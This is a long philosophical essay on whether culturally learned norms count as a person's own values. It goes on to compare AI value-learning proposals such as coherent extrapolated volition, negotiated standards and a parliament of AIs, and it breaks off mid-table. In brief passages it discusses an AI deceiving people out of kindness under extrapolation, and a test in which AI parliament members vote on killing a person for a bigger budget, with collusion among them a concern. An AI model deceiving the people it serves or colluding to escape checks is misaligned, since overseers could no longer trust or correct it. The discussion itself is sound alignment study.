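Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people care which desires they have. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order desire. Frankfurt gives most weight to second-order volitions, which are wishes for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire without the corresponding volition, if he wants to feel their craving in order to understand them but never wants it to make him take the drug.

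Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. All three take the drug, so an observer who recorded only that could not tell them apart. But the willing addict has made the craving his own, while the unwilling addict has sided with his wish to abstain and can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will.

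By this test the guilty woman's norm isn't hers, because she wants it to stop moving her. If she were glad to feel guilty, the norm would be hers, wherever it came from. Frankfurt allows that somebody might have deliberately made the willing addict an addict. That person and the addict could then both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who switch on the same light at the same moment can each be fully responsible for its being on. In a later paper, quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt writes of a man who is wholeheartedly behind his desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way".

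Sometimes a person's lack of inner conflict about a norm is itself worrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. Andrea Westlund points out that because the wife does all this willingly, Frankfurt's account seems to count her deference as her own, which many feminist philosophers find hard to accept.

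### Valuing and merely wanting

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order volition should have any special authority, since it is only another desire in the conflict. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins. Appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem. Frankfurt had replied that a decisive commitment to a desire settles the question at every higher order at once. Watson calls this arbitrary, because a person's refusal to consider higher orders doesn't explain why the desire she stopped at is her own.

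His own test rests on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex despite wanting it. One thinks sex is good and a celibate life better, so he gives up something he values. The other thinks his desires are the devil's work and believes he loses nothing by frustrating them.

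On this view, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. Watson applies this test to culture with the example of a woman brought up to think divorce is always wrong. She may still recoil from divorce after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. Her aversion is then like hunger or lust, a motive that persists whatever she judges best. But if she would defend the aversion on reflection, it is one of her values, even though she learned it as a child.

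The cool moment matters because some desires change people's judgement while they last. An insulted man may sincerely believe for a few minutes that he ought to hit someone, and later regret it.

Allan Gibbard drew a similar line for norms in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). To accept a norm is roughly to be ready to stand by it in discussion and to let it guide one. A person can be in the grip of a norm she doesn't accept. Gibbard's example is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks. They accepted a norm against hurting innocent people but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. Jonathan Birch, in an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), notes that Gibbard thought acceptance needs language, while even a dog can be in the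 grip of a norm. Birch thinks being in the grip of a norm covers several different things, from bare impulses to quite sophisticated ways of guiding action without conscious thought. Heyes's Victorian child, who stands up whenever an adult comes in, falls somewhere in that range.

These tests work best for articulate people. Watson admits that the idea that most of us have coherent plans for life is partly a fiction, though he thinks we all have some long-term aims we would defend. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* addresses the worry that reflective self-endorsement demands more self-knowledge than most people have. If a Fijian woman has never wondered about her food taboos, that alone shouldn't disqualify them as her own values.

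### How the value got there

Any test of a person's present state of mind faces another difficulty, because thorough enough conditioning could make their desires, second-order desires and judgements all agree. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that a whole life can be "coherently" manipulated just as a single set of desires can. He accepts that nobody is self-made, so he needs a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones.

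Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman settled on for a desire to be a person's own. She must not have resisted the desire's development when she attended to it, or she would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Values that children learn in a religious sect that punishes them for asking questions fail these conditions, even if the children grow up contented.

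The test has an awkward consequence when people are glad of a result but hate the process that produced it. A woman whose schoolmaster taught her French by beating her may love the language and still say that she would have resisted his methods. It would be strange to conclude that her love of French isn't hers. The test also depends on how a child would respond if she could watch her own upbringing with an adult's understanding, which nobody can observe. Quante (2012), in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, describes how Christman later replaced the idea of identifying with a desire with the weaker requirement that a person not feel alienated from it. Someone who has never thought much about her values can meet that requirement more easily.

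Mele uses a more drastic case, in which an exceptionally kind woman has worked for years to become kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. She approves of her new desires and could defend them when calm, so both Frankfurt's and Watson's tests seem to count them as hers. Mele thinks she isn't responsible for what she does. In his view, a person isn't responsible for an action if two conditions are met. First, she was responsible for her long-held values, and they ruled out even wanting to do it. Second, recent manipulation has reversed those values so thoroughly that she either can't act otherwise or has an ability to do so that depends on the implanted values.

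This condition concerns responsibility, which is not quite the same as ownership, but the intuition behind it applies to both. The condition requires only that certain things did not happen in the person's past. Mele does not require a good history because of a thought experiment about Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, her values could be her own in the first second of her life. An ordinary child isn't like Athena, but she also differs from the kind woman, because her parents' teaching did not overwrite values she had spent years building.

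### A self that society made

Copp's account in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* (2007) centres on that difference. He imagines Mr. Lonely, an unhappy man who joins a religious cult for company and gradually takes on its values. If the members threaten to withdraw their friendship unless he conforms, they manipulate him and reduce his autonomy. Even if nobody means to manipulate him, he loses some autonomy if he fails to notice a change he could have resisted. But if he sees what is happening and lets it happen because he values friendship, he loses none.

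A child has no such choice, because at first she has no values to base it on. Copp compares her to a robot whose builders put a set of values into its brain before switching it on. The builders don't override anyone, because no agent exists until they finish. If the robot then governs its life by those values, it might well be autonomous. In the same way, upbringing helps create the person who will later govern herself.

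Copp goes further and argues that people would rarely be autonomous without a society. He defines values as deep concerns and policies whose success or failure affects a person's self-esteem. Someone who had never lived under shared norms would have few concepts of things to value and would spend her life meeting her immediate needs. His claim is about what normally happens, like the claim that fish eggs develop into fish even though predators eat most of them.

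The argument is persuasive about ordinary childhoods but weaker when the teachers want a particular kind of adult. Builders who gave a robot the Deferential Wife's values would not override an existing agent either, yet one might still think they had wronged the robot. Copp also calls the child a blank slate, which is hard to believe given the evidence from twins. If a father trains a timid boy to fight, the training works against the boy's temperament, even if the boy doesn't yet have values.

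Relational accounts of autonomy give society a part in it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two kinds. On causal accounts, parents, teachers and friends help a person develop the abilities that autonomy needs, and bad relationships can stunt those abilities. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that a slave isn't autonomous even if he approves of his condition, because he lacks power over the direction of his life. That seems right about autonomy, but it doesn't settle whether his values are his own. A slave's love of his children is his own, and so is his religion if he believes in it, although he controls almost nothing.

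### Nobody chose their genes

People often suspect a norm simply because society put it into someone's head, which is no reason to single out norms. The suspicion depends on a general premise that no motive is a person's own if something outside her produced it without her consent, and that premise rules out every motive. Nobody consented to their genes, so it rules out a liking for sweetness and, so far as genes explain it, love for one's children. It also rules out lessons from experience, because genes largely determine what a person finds rewarding and her surroundings determine what she can try. Copp draws the same parallel when he says that a person's lack of control over the biological process that created her doesn't prevent her from being autonomous, and neither does her lack of control over the social one.

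Someone could accept the premise and conclude that nobody has motives of their own. *Castle's Choice* gives a related argument against the view that people could be autonomous even if earlier events determined all their choices. A man who has been secretly conditioned to do someone else's bidding obviously lacks autonomy. If there is no relevant difference between him and a person whose choices follow from earlier events, that person lacks autonomy too. The tests above are attempts to find such a difference. Even someone who thinks they fail would need a word for the difference between the willing addict and the unwilling one, because the two want different kinds of help.

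The symmetry argument shows that an outside origin isn't enough to disqualify a norm as a person's own value, but something else about cultural origins might be. For instance, people often promote norms that benefit them, as a lord benefits when his serfs value obedience. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work to argue that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately imposed moral rules. If so, people did not pick up these rules by copying whomever they liked, as Boyd and Richerson's models assume. Genes have no intentions, so cultural and genetic origins differ in this respect.

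But whether a norm serves its backer's interest is not a reliable test of whether people own it. Parents have an interest in raising honest children, and children who grow up honest are not victims of their parents. Cofnas's coalitions were trying to promote the common good. The backer's interest matters most when the backer protects it by keeping people from thinking about the norm, for example by punishing doubters or hiding the alternatives, and Christman's second condition already covers those cases.

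A norm may be a person's own even if she could easily have had a different one. A Turkana man adopted at birth by a family in Lamalera would have learned to divide whales instead of raiding for cattle. But his genes were just as much a matter of luck, since his parents could have had a different child with a different temperament. People also don't love their husbands and wives any less for having met them by chance.

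Harm to the person who holds a norm is a better reason to doubt that it is her own value, but inherited appetites, such as the liking for sugar, also do harm. A climber may know that mountaineering will probably kill her and still value it more than anything else. Harm is a reason to ask whether she has thought about the danger and still wants to climb.

Of the four contrasts between norms and inherited motives, timing comes closest to a real difference. A person receives her genes before she has any values, but she can acquire a norm at forty, after decades of forming values. Only a late change can overwrite an existing self, as happened to the kind woman. Even this difference has exceptions, because genes help cause the new desires of puberty, which people don't choose and which begin when they already have plans. None of the four contrasts puts all norms on one side and all inherited motives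 on the other, so each motive has to be examined individually.

### Examining genes and memes

The psychologist Keith Stanovich recommended that examination in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He begins with Dawkins's picture of organisms as vehicles for their genes. A gene can spread even when it makes its carrier miserable, so a person has no reason to adopt reproductive success as her own goal. People who use contraception already ignore that goal. Stanovich then applies the same reasoning to memes. An idea may spread because it helps the people who hold it, because it suits their inborn inclinations, or because it includes an instruction to convert others and a ban on doubting it. A person therefore has reason to examine her customs as well as her instincts.

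Stanovich therefore advises people to be wary of ideas that endanger their bodies, goals that close off many other goals, false beliefs, and above all ideas that discourage anyone from evaluating them. His argument requires only that what makes a norm spread can differ from what is good for the people who hold it, so it doesn't depend on memes copying themselves faithfully.

But she has to examine her motives by some standard, and she learned that standard too, as well as any others she might check it against. Respect for evidence is a cultural variant, and so is the idea that keeping one's options open is part of a good life. An Old Order Anabaptist might think that a person with unlimited options has missed the point of a vow.

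Stanovich replies with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared our knowledge to a ship that its sailors must repair at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Watson gives a reason to think that we must revise our ends in the same way. A person can reject one set of ends only from the standpoint of another set that she accepts, so if she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint left.

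This is a good answer to the claim that the regress makes examination pointless. A woman can use her belief in fairness to criticise what her family taught her about servants, even though her family also taught her to be fair. But the answer has two limits. First, people who begin with very different beliefs may still hold very different beliefs after examining them. Second, where one teacher supplied every belief, as in a closed cult, each belief will support the others, so a member needs contact with outsiders more than she needs reflection.

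### Wishes shaped by narrow options

Even a wish that survives reflection may have formed because nothing better was available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls such a wish an adaptive preference and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and stops wanting them. An unconscious process relieves the fox of the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. He hasn't learned anything new about the grapes or deliberately resigned himself to doing without them.

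Elster suggested that if a person wants something and is free to take it or leave it, necessity can't have shaped the want. That test is less reliable for norms learned in childhood, which can outlast the conditions that made them necessary.

Martha Nussbaum is more concerned with people who never saw a better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her account of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the beatings were bad, but that putting up with them was part of being a wife. Unlike the fox, she never persuaded herself that she liked her situation. Watson's test would distinguish what she tolerated from what she valued. Vasanti eventually left, with help from her brothers and later a loan from a women's organisation.

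Philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences can be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman might stay with an abusive husband after reflecting critically on the alternatives and rejecting them. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that this restricts their education and movement, but they also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating women like these as dupes, since they understand the bargain they have made.

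Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences without deciding whether the people who have them are autonomous. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better conditions. A woman who feeds her sons before herself may have an adaptive preference about food and still run her own life sensibly in every other way.

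Khader's last condition suggests how to treat a stated wish. Harm and narrow options are reasons to look further, but the best evidence comes from widening the options and asking again. If women who gain an income and a safe place to live stop saying that beatings are part of marriage, their earlier acceptance was poor evidence of what they wanted. If the Pirzadi women kept the veil when they could drop it without losing anything else, it would be wrong to discount their wish. Discounting a wish doesn't give anyone permission to override it. A woman who says she wants to stay in her marriage may know that leaving would put her in more danger.

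An adaptive preference differs from a false report. The man who tells his assistant what the neighbours would like to hear knows that he wants to keep his money, and he might admit it in private. A woman with an adaptive preference is sincere, so privacy alone would not change her answer.

### Ownership and justification

A value can be entirely someone's own and still be wrong. Sincere slaveholders, for example, defended slavery even when they were thinking calmly. Debunking arguments are meant to show, from a value's origin, that a person lacks justification for it, even if it is her own.

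Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. But you no longer have any reason to hold the belief, because you would have held it whether or not it was true.

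A little probability makes the point exact. When someone turns out to hold a belief, the odds that it is true should change by the factor

P(belief | true) / P(belief | false)

The pill makes both probabilities equal, so the factor is 1 and the belief isn't evidence of anything. According to a debunking argument about morality, the factor is close to 1 for moral beliefs too. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection strongly influenced our values and that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce. She concluded that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths. Joyce argues that an innate capacity for moral judgement evolved because it fostered cooperation, and that we can explain our moral beliefs this way without any moral facts.

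Some of these arguments challenge all moral beliefs, and others only a few. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, think that evolution undermines egoism but not the principle of caring impartially about everyone. Dale and Saad find the arguments against all moral beliefs less plausible, because if an argument would overturn most of what we believe, we may do better to reject it. Street concludes that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. If so, the origin of those attitudes does not count against moral beliefs, just as nobody thinks the rules of etiquette are mistaken because people made them up.

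Cofnas points out that much of morality may come from what he calls social selection, rather than the natural selection most debunkers have in mind. If early human groups agreed on rules and punished those who broke them, people inclined to obey would have left more children. He treats this as a kind of gene–culture coevolution. Unlike natural selection, it involves people acting with a purpose, so early humans could have worked out some moral truths by reasoning and enforced rules based on them. Over many generations, punishment would then have favoured inborn moral feelings that matched those truths.

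Cofnas thinks this is possible but probably did not happen. There is evidence that early humans designed rules to protect their independence and advance their shared interests. Those aims are enough to explain the rules, so he sees no need to suppose that anyone also knew objective moral truths. More generally, he rejects moral facts because they add nothing to the explanation of our beliefs. But someone who thinks that protecting people's independence and interests is simply what morality requires could say that the rule makers were aiming at the moral truth all along. This is a disagreement about what would make a moral belief true, since both sides can accept the same history.

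Cultural variation gives a simpler reason for doubt. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied philosophy at Oxford in his day tended to accept a distinction about meaning that those who had studied at Harvard rejected. He accepted it himself, and it disturbed him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. The fact that someone would have believed otherwise in a different setting does little to show that a conviction isn't their own, but it is a good reason to look at the arguments again.

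### Three norms compared

Nobody has run all these tests on people who follow the food taboo, answer insults or share with strangers, so the verdicts below are guesses based on what researchers recorded about each norm.

| Test | Food taboo in pregnancy | Retaliation for insults | Generosity to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she want this motive to win? | Probably | Some men do | Usually |
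| Watson: would she defend it in a cool moment? | Yes, as protection for the baby | Many would | Usually |
| Gibbard: does she accept it? | Yes | Some accept it, others are only in its grip | Usually |
| Christman: would she have let it develop? | Probably | Doubtful if others shamed him into it | Probably |
| Mele: did manipulation reverse her older values? | No | No | No |
| Copp: does her self-esteem depend on it? | A little | Strongly | It varies |
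| Oshana: does she have power over her own choices? | Yes, but others scold her if she refuses | More in Michigan than on a lawless frontier | Yes, in an anonymous game |
| Khader: is it an adaptive preference? | Probably not | Possibly, where the law was weak | Probably not |
| Debunking: did its origin track a good reason for it? | Largely | Only where it deters attacks | Disputed |

The taboo passes most of the tests, but women on Yasawa seem to value it mainly as a means to having healthy babies. If one of them learned that the freshwater eels she avoids are harmless, she could start eating them and would probably feel she had lost nothing. She values the baby's health, and the taboo is a belief about how to protect it. But if she would still avoid the eels out of respect for her grandmother, the custom matters to her in itself.

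Debunking also works differently here, because the taboo depends on a matter of fact, and knowing its history can make it more credible. Suppose that cultural evolution makes a taboo four times as likely to develop around a toxic fish as around a harmless one. The taboo's existence then multiplies the odds that the fish is toxic by four, even if every explanation the villagers give is wrong.

The tests give the most conflicting results for honour. Southerners' answers to surveys, given when nobody had just insulted them, suggest that many accept the norm. Honour is also the most closely tied to self-esteem, so on Copp's account it may be the most personal of the three. Yet the man who walked straight at the football player had no time for a considered judgement, and may have been in the grip of a norm he would disown an hour later. On Christman's test, a history of taunts and beatings would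 count against the norm being a man's own. The norm may also be a case of sour grapes, since men who couldn't call a sheriff may have come to despise those who would.

A student with no herd can't justify the norm by its supposed origin in deterring thieves. He might say that cattle were never his reason for hitting anyone, and that a man should not let himself be humiliated. The norm can be his own value even if that is a poor justification for hitting people.

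We have less reason to doubt that generosity to strangers is a person's own value, provided that he wants to give. A villager who gives because he fears gossip, or who would stop as soon as others did, may value his reputation or fair exchange instead. It is harder to judge whether generosity is justified than whether the taboo is. A norm of generosity could have spread because it helped groups compete or made trade easier, and neither fact shows that strangers deserve help. But Street believes that moral truths depend on what people would endorse after reflection. If she is right, a giver who would still endorse his generosity after learning why the norm spread has as good a justification as anyone could have.

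## Which values a learner should aim at

Even if an assistant knows that a man's sense of honour is his own by every test philosophers have proposed, somebody still has to decide what the assistant should do when he wants revenge for an insult. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls this a normative problem, distinct from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. It also borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The assistant can't serve all five at once if the insulted man instructs it to find the other man's address, intends to hit him, prefers an apology to a fight, has an interest in staying out of prison, and values courage.

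Researchers have made at least five proposals for what an AI should serve, and they disagree most about the values people learn from their culture.

### Evolved preferences only

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans share because they evolved. Examples include a liking for flowers, parks, mild weather, truth, beauty and honesty. The definition also covers the compromises that let social animals live together, such as a sense of fairness. Defining values this way would give a machine a scientific question to research and a theory of when evolved wants go wrong, as the taste for sugar does. The author admits that evolutionary psychology is far from answering the question and that many of its current explanations are just plausible stories.

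Shared preferences produce only a partial ordering, which leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, four possible futures, one of which is human extinction, can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways without ties. If people's shared intuitions imply only that extinction is the worst, six of these rankings remain possible. In the author's view, evolved intuitions clearly imply that killing everyone is wrong, but they don't settle how to weigh individual rights against the cohesion of the group. Societies fill such gaps with their own norms, and the definition doesn't determine which of those norms to use unless it takes a society's circumstances into account.

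If we take away every motive that varies between cultures, a Fijian mother still wants a healthy baby but no longer has a food taboo. The Southerner still wants respect but no longer feels obliged to fight for it. Players in the ultimatum game still care about fairness, but not about any particular share. Nothing is left of a vow of celibacy or a religious fast except the general needs it may have met, such as belonging. The proposal doesn't forbid such practices, but it gives a machine no reason to protect them. If a fast died out because it was inconvenient, the machine would not count that as a loss, even if some people had cared about the fast more than about their comfort.

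The motives that remain without culture aren't all kind, either. A commenter on the post objects that evolved values include dominance and loyalty to one's tribe, while concern for all humanity is "a late and strange development". If so, removing culture could remove the norms that protect strangers while leaving the motives for attacking them. One reply, found in the post, is that fairness covers every member of one's society and that worldwide trade has made everyone a member. But this uses a fact about modern life to decide how far an evolved intuition extends. The Kenyan herders did not extend it that far, since they were much less willing to help people from culturally distant groups.

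Evolved motives may also be inseparable from learned ones. Chudek and Henrich think that people evolved a psychology for acquiring norms. If they are right, the wish to live by the rules of one's community may itself be an evolved preference, and the definition would then include cultural norms. The post's author accepts something similar in the discussion. If people who grow up in a dangerous society value cohesion more, and this tendency is an adaptation, it would count as a conditional human value. A taste for retaliation where the law is weak might qualify in the same way, as a value for a frontier herder but not for a student from a safe suburb, even if both felt an insult equally.

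### The values people have now

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from what a person values now, regardless of how they came to value it. He argues that people's choices are a poor guide to these values. In one test, children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. A learner that relied on their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

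Sotala's own definition uses the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, a situation one step before a reward of 10 has a value of 9, and one two steps before it has a value of 8.1. Value therefore spreads backwards from a reward, as it did to the rats' visual cue. Fear spreads in the same way, so someone who is afraid of snakes may begin to avoid zoos, and later any occasion on which a friend might suggest visiting one.

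Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person was rewarded, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain may store a concept's value as the feelings attached to it. On this account, a boy whose family praises him for standing up to a bully, a cheat and a rude neighbour may form a concept of honour that covers all three situations and feels good in itself. The value would then be his own, even though his culture determined what his family praised.

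Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, which Geoffrey Miller criticised for neglecting genes, adds that values depend on context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains how a friend's smile can create a value. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Those thoughts then influence the person more in similar situations, and Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. An insulted man may have one shard that favours revenge when other men are watching and another that favours caution when he thinks about his children. An assistant that served his present values would have to decide which situation showed what he wanted.

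Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, holds that culture also sets terminal values, meaning things people want for their own sake. His example is a jihadist who gives up his life for a reward in the afterlife. But if the man would stay home once he stopped believing in the afterlife, his sacrifice was only a means, and culture gave him a false belief about how to get what he wanted. Better examples are someone who would die for his faith without expecting any reward, and the man who eats chili alone because he likes the burn.

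Oliveira and colleagues, who studied onion-sharing in a cooking game, argue that because cultures differ, an AI should learn the moral code of the community it works in, much as a child does. Language models may already do some of this. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that they absorb human values from their training text, and that people could not write down most of these values because they are unaware of relying on them. Such text mixes evolved and cultural values, so a model that learns from it has no list of evolved preferences to fall back on.

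The main objection to serving present values is that some of them rest on mistakes or on conditions that no longer exist. Sotala thinks a learner could cope with this if it learned why people held a value. American law used to give landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala thinks the law changed because owners lost little and everyone gained a new way to travel. A machine might have predicted this change if it had learned what people got from owning land, but it could not have done so from the old rule alone.

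If a man has come to value honour for its own sake, as Sotala's definition allows, it would be wrong to conclude from this reasoning that he no longer needs revenge once the police protect his property. Sotala also proposes, only as a conjecture, giving more weight to what people like than to what they merely feel driven to do. This would help with compulsions, but it would also give less weight to duties that nobody enjoys, including some good ones.

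### Values after growing up together

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agreed. He meant this as a starting point from which humanity could choose a different arrangement, and he was already revising the idea as he wrote.

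In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea.

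This is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and it settles the matter for an avenger who wishes he could let insults go, but not for a man who is proud of his code of honor and wants to live up to it better. Becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him quicker to retaliate. In his case, whether he would change his mind depends on what he would learn from other people.

Yudkowsky includes other people because nobody becomes who they are "alone in a padded cell", and because he hopes that social influences would make people nicer. The AI therefore has to simulate cultural evolution, and the result can depend on who grows up with whom. Suppose that 80% of one village and 30% of another believe in avenging insults, but everyone has the same psychology and tends to copy the majority, as in Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity. If the villages grow up separately, everyone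 in the first becomes an avenger and nobody in the second does. If they grow up together and are the same size, avengers start as 55% of the population and eventually everyone becomes one. If the second village is instead three times as large, avengers start as 42.5% and disappear.

Real people also argue and learn facts, so this example exaggerates the effect of numbers. Yudkowsky would also let people decide which social influences to include, and they might leave out blind conformity. But people from different cultures might also make that choice differently. An Old Order Anabaptist may regard deference to the community as wisdom, while a philosopher may see it as pressure to conform.

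Yudkowsky expected some of these problems. He says the AI should leave a decision open or shut down safely if it can't predict what people would want, and should need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, but doesn't mind as long as people would be glad to live with any of them. He is more worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice, and that the other 80% might vote to exclude them. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the process but not alter it.

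Several later papers doubt that people's wishes would converge. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025) objects that the proposal treats deep disagreements about values as errors that enough reflection would remove. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also aims to look beyond people's current wishes, but does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and discover that they have the same extrapolated volition.

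In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, cautious al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice would stop an atheist from ruining the future with his AI. They can't expect him to obey the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate everyone's wishes, which both sides could accept. But they accept this partly because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam in the end. People can agree on the procedure while expecting opposite results, so their agreement is not evidence that their values would converge.

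Nobody has shown whether people from different cultures would converge under the conditions Yudkowsky imagines. Better information should bring them closer where they share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, as when two communities both want healthy babies but avoid different fish. It is less likely to settle whether a good man avenges an insult or forgives it. American-born daughters of immigrants still differed in ways that matched their parents' countries of origin, so one generation in a shared society doesn't remove every difference. But Yudkowsky imagines much more learning and reflection than any real generation has had.

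*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, would limit what extrapolation can justify. Yudkowsky's proposal would let an AI deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception. The paper instead sets accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness as minimum requirements, because almost any set of goals depends on them, and otherwise leaves room for different values. This is sensible as a rule for machines, but it isn't culturally neutral. What counts as lawful, for example, differs between a society where courts settle quarrels and one where the law permits a family to take revenge.

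### Standards that people negotiate

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that an AI should serve the preferences of its user, its developer or all humanity. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values and that a rational person need not act as if maximising a single score. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a person who consistently seeks revenge can satisfy it as well as one who consistently seeks peace.

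"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate those standards. Victims of revenge had no such say in honour norms. People could agree on the standards while keeping different values. For example, an avenger and a pacifist can agree that assistants shouldn't help with assaults, because either of them could be the next victim.

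*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture that governs AI agents through contracts and presents it as a way to put Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach into practice in large organisations. A contract states what an agent may do, so nobody has to infer the user's preferences or rely on the agent's goodwill. Contract law also has a long record of handling disputes. But a contract mainly protects the people who sign it. The man who delivered the insult is not a party to the avenger's agreement with a software company, so his safety depends on the general law or on standards someone negotiated for him.

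The most serious difficulty with negotiated standards is that they are themselves social norms, which powerful people can shape. A poor villager may accept a bad rule because she has no better offer, much as people with few options come to want only what they can get. Letting every stakeholder take part doesn't make them equal. A defender can reply that open negotiation at least makes the rule and its supporters visible, so people can challenge it later. An assistant that learns from behaviour may adopt the same unfair norm without anyone having agreed to it. This is a good reason to prefer negotiation, provided that the people who lose from a standard can reopen it in practice.

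### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad suggest that capable AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little when they encounter debunking arguments, an approach that does not require settling which moral view is right. An AI that ignored all such arguments might keep bad values, but one that accepted a bad argument might abandon good values, which could be catastrophic if the AI were powerful.

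Their solution is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, developers adjust three copies of GPT-4 so that one reasons as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who believes in moral duties that hold whatever the consequences), and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The developers then give them made-up evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The members vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget for the parliament. They don't know that the person is made up. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

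This protects people only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three members wrongly approves a harmful act one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three approve it 0.8% of the time. But if half of each member's errors come from a shared blind spot that misleads them all one time in ten, all three approve it about 10% of the time. Adding more members would barely reduce that figure. Three models trained on much the same text may well share a culture's blind spots, even if one is labeled a utilitarian and another a deontologist.

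Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training data, testing the parliament in simulations, and possibly giving humans a veto. They also consider making members vote without talking to each other, to prevent groupthink and collusion. They acknowledge that the approach assumes waiting is safer than acting, which is false in combat or on a motorway. Requiring consensus can also block good decisions. If each member independently approves a good act 90% of the time, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, but ten will all approve it only 35% of the time.

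### Revenge and resignation

Suppose a man feels bound to avenge a public insult and asks his assistant to help him find and beat the person responsible. No one has tested the five proposals on a request like this, so the table shows what each one seems to imply.

| Proposal | What the assistant considers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved preferences only | His wish for respect, and everyone's wish not to be hurt | Suggests ways to regain respect without violence |
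| Present values | His honour code and whatever else he cares about now | Helps him if honour matters most to him |
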